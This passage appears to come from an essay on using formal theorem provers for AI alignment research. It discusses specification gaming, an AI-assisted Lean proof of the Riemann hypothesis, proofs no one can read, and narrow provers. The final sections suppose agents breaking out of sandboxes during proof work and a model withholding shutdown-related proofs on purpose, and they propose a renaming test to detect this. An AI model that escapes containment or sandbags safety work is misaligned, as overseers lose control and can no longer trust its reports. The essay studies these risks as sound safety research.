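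  ⟨[], List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

Each function satisfies a type that someone might carelessly specify when they want a sorting program. The type of `sortA` requires only that it take a list of numbers and return a list of numbers, so it can return its input. The type of `sortB` also requires the output to be in order, so it can return an empty list, which is always in order. A stricter type could also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The prover would then have to supply a real sorting program, but that program might be too slow to use.

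The commenter's argument therefore holds for programs that people can specify completely, including limits on running time. A superhuman prover would be excellent at writing a compiler or a cryptographic library, but much less useful for building a website that customers like or deciding which experiment an AI company should run next. The case for using provers on alignment has the same limit, since it also requires people to say exactly what they want.

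AI research may fall partly inside that boundary, since much of it is programming with quick tests. The commenter who raised informal checking expects AI that is superhuman at easily checked tasks to speed up AI research substantially. He guesses that fully automating research engineering would make AI progress about three times as fast, but notes that this automation would also require some ability outside formal domains.

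The proof of the Riemann hypothesis hasn't settled how far mathematical ability carries over to other tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to campaign about the dangers of advanced AI, described the hypothesis as the result people had named in advance as a warning sign. Understanding AI says this is possible, but that models might also solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Researchers could learn more by training copies of one model on different amounts of formal mathematics and testing them on tasks that have no formal answer.

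Some researchers would go beyond provers and deliberately speed up the abilities that alignment needs most, such as philosophical reasoning. In 2026 a critic gave three reasons against this:

1. Alignment research and capability research are held back by many of the same weaknesses, especially poor reasoning where no answer key exists. Techniques that fix them tend to spread. The instruction "let's think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get better answers, and it helped to inspire today's reasoning models.
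2. Faster AI progress leaves less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as building support for a pause.
3. Handing alignment research to AI requires AI that people can trust, and trust will probably be in shorter supply than ability.

The third reason mostly doesn't apply to a dedicated formal prover, because people can accept its proofs without trusting the prover. The first reason applies only in part, because the prover has an answer key for everything it does. However, the critic cites evidence that training on logic puzzles improved models on unrelated mathematics tests. The second reason still applies if prover research speeds up AI in general.

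The argument is stronger for AI that helps people decide what to prove. Deciding what to prove is the kind of reasoning without an answer key that the critic worries about, and Kaarel and other sceptics think it is most of the problem. Restricting AI help to proofs reduces the spillover but leaves out the part of alignment research where help would be most useful.

### Proofs nobody can read

A prover that works without human guidance will often return proofs that people can't follow. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying of it, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". On 25 November 2026, five days after the original's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version they wrote with Claude. Rubinstein reports that it has about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million and that six kernels accepted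 it.

Human understanding has come more slowly. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses that it doesn't prove. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, two other accounts run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and at the start of December no independent reviewer had fully reviewed either.

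MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note on 2 December. The note proves that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if a weighted sum over prime numbers stays below a certain limit, because a zero of Riemann's function in the wrong place would make the sum exceed it. The note doesn't prove that the sum stays below the limit, which is the hardest part and still rests on the Lean proof.

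Experts are confident that the theorem is true but are still working out why. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize, International Business Times reports. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard.

The mathematician Brian Conrad objected strongly to the release and, according to Off the Kuff, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Conrad was also the thesis adviser of Alessandro Masullo, who released an incomplete proof of his own on the same day after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad judged Masullo's draft credible and free of major gaps. An expert can follow its reasoning, though no kernel has certified it, whereas Alpöge's proof was certified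 within a day but still has no full explanation.

A safety team that only wants a guarantee should prefer the certificate to a readable proof. For example, the verification conditions for the claim that an agent's software never writes outside the agent's folder may be long and dull, but the operator only needs to know that they are true. If an engineer changes the software, the prover can run again. A readable proof would be no safer, and might be less safe if the need to explain it tempted people to accept a step without checking.

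For a theory of agents, a proof needs to be understandable as well as valid. The proofs about utility indifference in shutdown problems are short enough for a reader to see that everything depends on one term, the value the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The problems with the coin and the mechanical arm come from that same term. A million-line proof of the same theorem would be just as valid, but researchers would find it much harder to see where to look for problems, or to judge whether the theorem roughly holds for a real system that only approximately meets its assumptions.

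Researchers can find out which assumptions a theorem needs without reading its proof. They can remove each assumption in turn and ask the prover for a new proof or a counterexample. A theorem with ten assumptions would take ten queries, and the prover would have to answer all of them. The counterexamples might be more useful than the original proof, since each describes a specific way for the result to fail.

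A person and a machine can also divide the work, as Holtz did. The person writes and understands a short proof that the agent will accept correction if some quantity stays below a limit, and the machine proves that the quantity stays below that limit. People would understand what safety depends on, though not why the limit holds. This arrangement looks promising for agent foundations because theorists would learn which quantity to measure in a real system.

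Formal proofs can also help people understand an argument. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes how a team led by Johan Commelin verified a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze and, guided by Lean, simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had already written an argument for human readers, so the team had a much better start than Alpöge's readers did. Mathematicians who worked with Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that they learned something even from failed attempts, because a formal sketch marks each unproved step, so an expert can ignore the rest.

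Unreadable proofs also bring back the problem of checking statements. Root.cz reports that Axiom extended the Riemann result to a wider class of functions in late November. The code passes its checks but takes three published theorems as axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the formal versions match the published theorems, because a mistake there could invalidate the extension without causing an error message.

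### What would favour building a narrow prover

A new narrow prover for open conjectures would be hard to justify on present evidence, because AlphaProof alone solved none of nine problems that a simple loop around a general model could solve. Verification conditions are a better prospect because they are numerous, often repetitive, and need little knowledge of the wider world. Researchers could compare the two kinds of system on a few hundred unsolved conditions from software that controls AI agents, with the same budget for each. A team might accept a somewhat lower success rate from the narrow prover because the team could run it without elaborate restrictions.

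The team would also need evidence that the prover was narrow. One test is to train it further on a few thousand examples of ordinary programming or conversation. If that turned it into a capable general assistant, it must have learned much more than logic, and the main reason for building it would disappear.

The case for a narrow system would also be stronger if agents built on general models repeatedly broke out of their sandboxes while working on proofs, since a less capable prover that couldn't do this would be much more attractive. Access could matter too. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and if companies kept their best provers to themselves, alignment researchers might have to build their own.

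The most useful evidence would be about proofs that a general model withholds. A checker catches false proofs, but it can't show whether a model that reports failure really tried. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same theorem with different names for its terms. One version could describe an overseer who can shut an agent down, and the other a traffic controller who can stop a train. The names don't affect Lean's check, and both versions give the model a familiar story to reason with. If the model regularly proved the train version but not the shutdown version, there would be good reason to want a second prover whose results don't depend on what the names mean.
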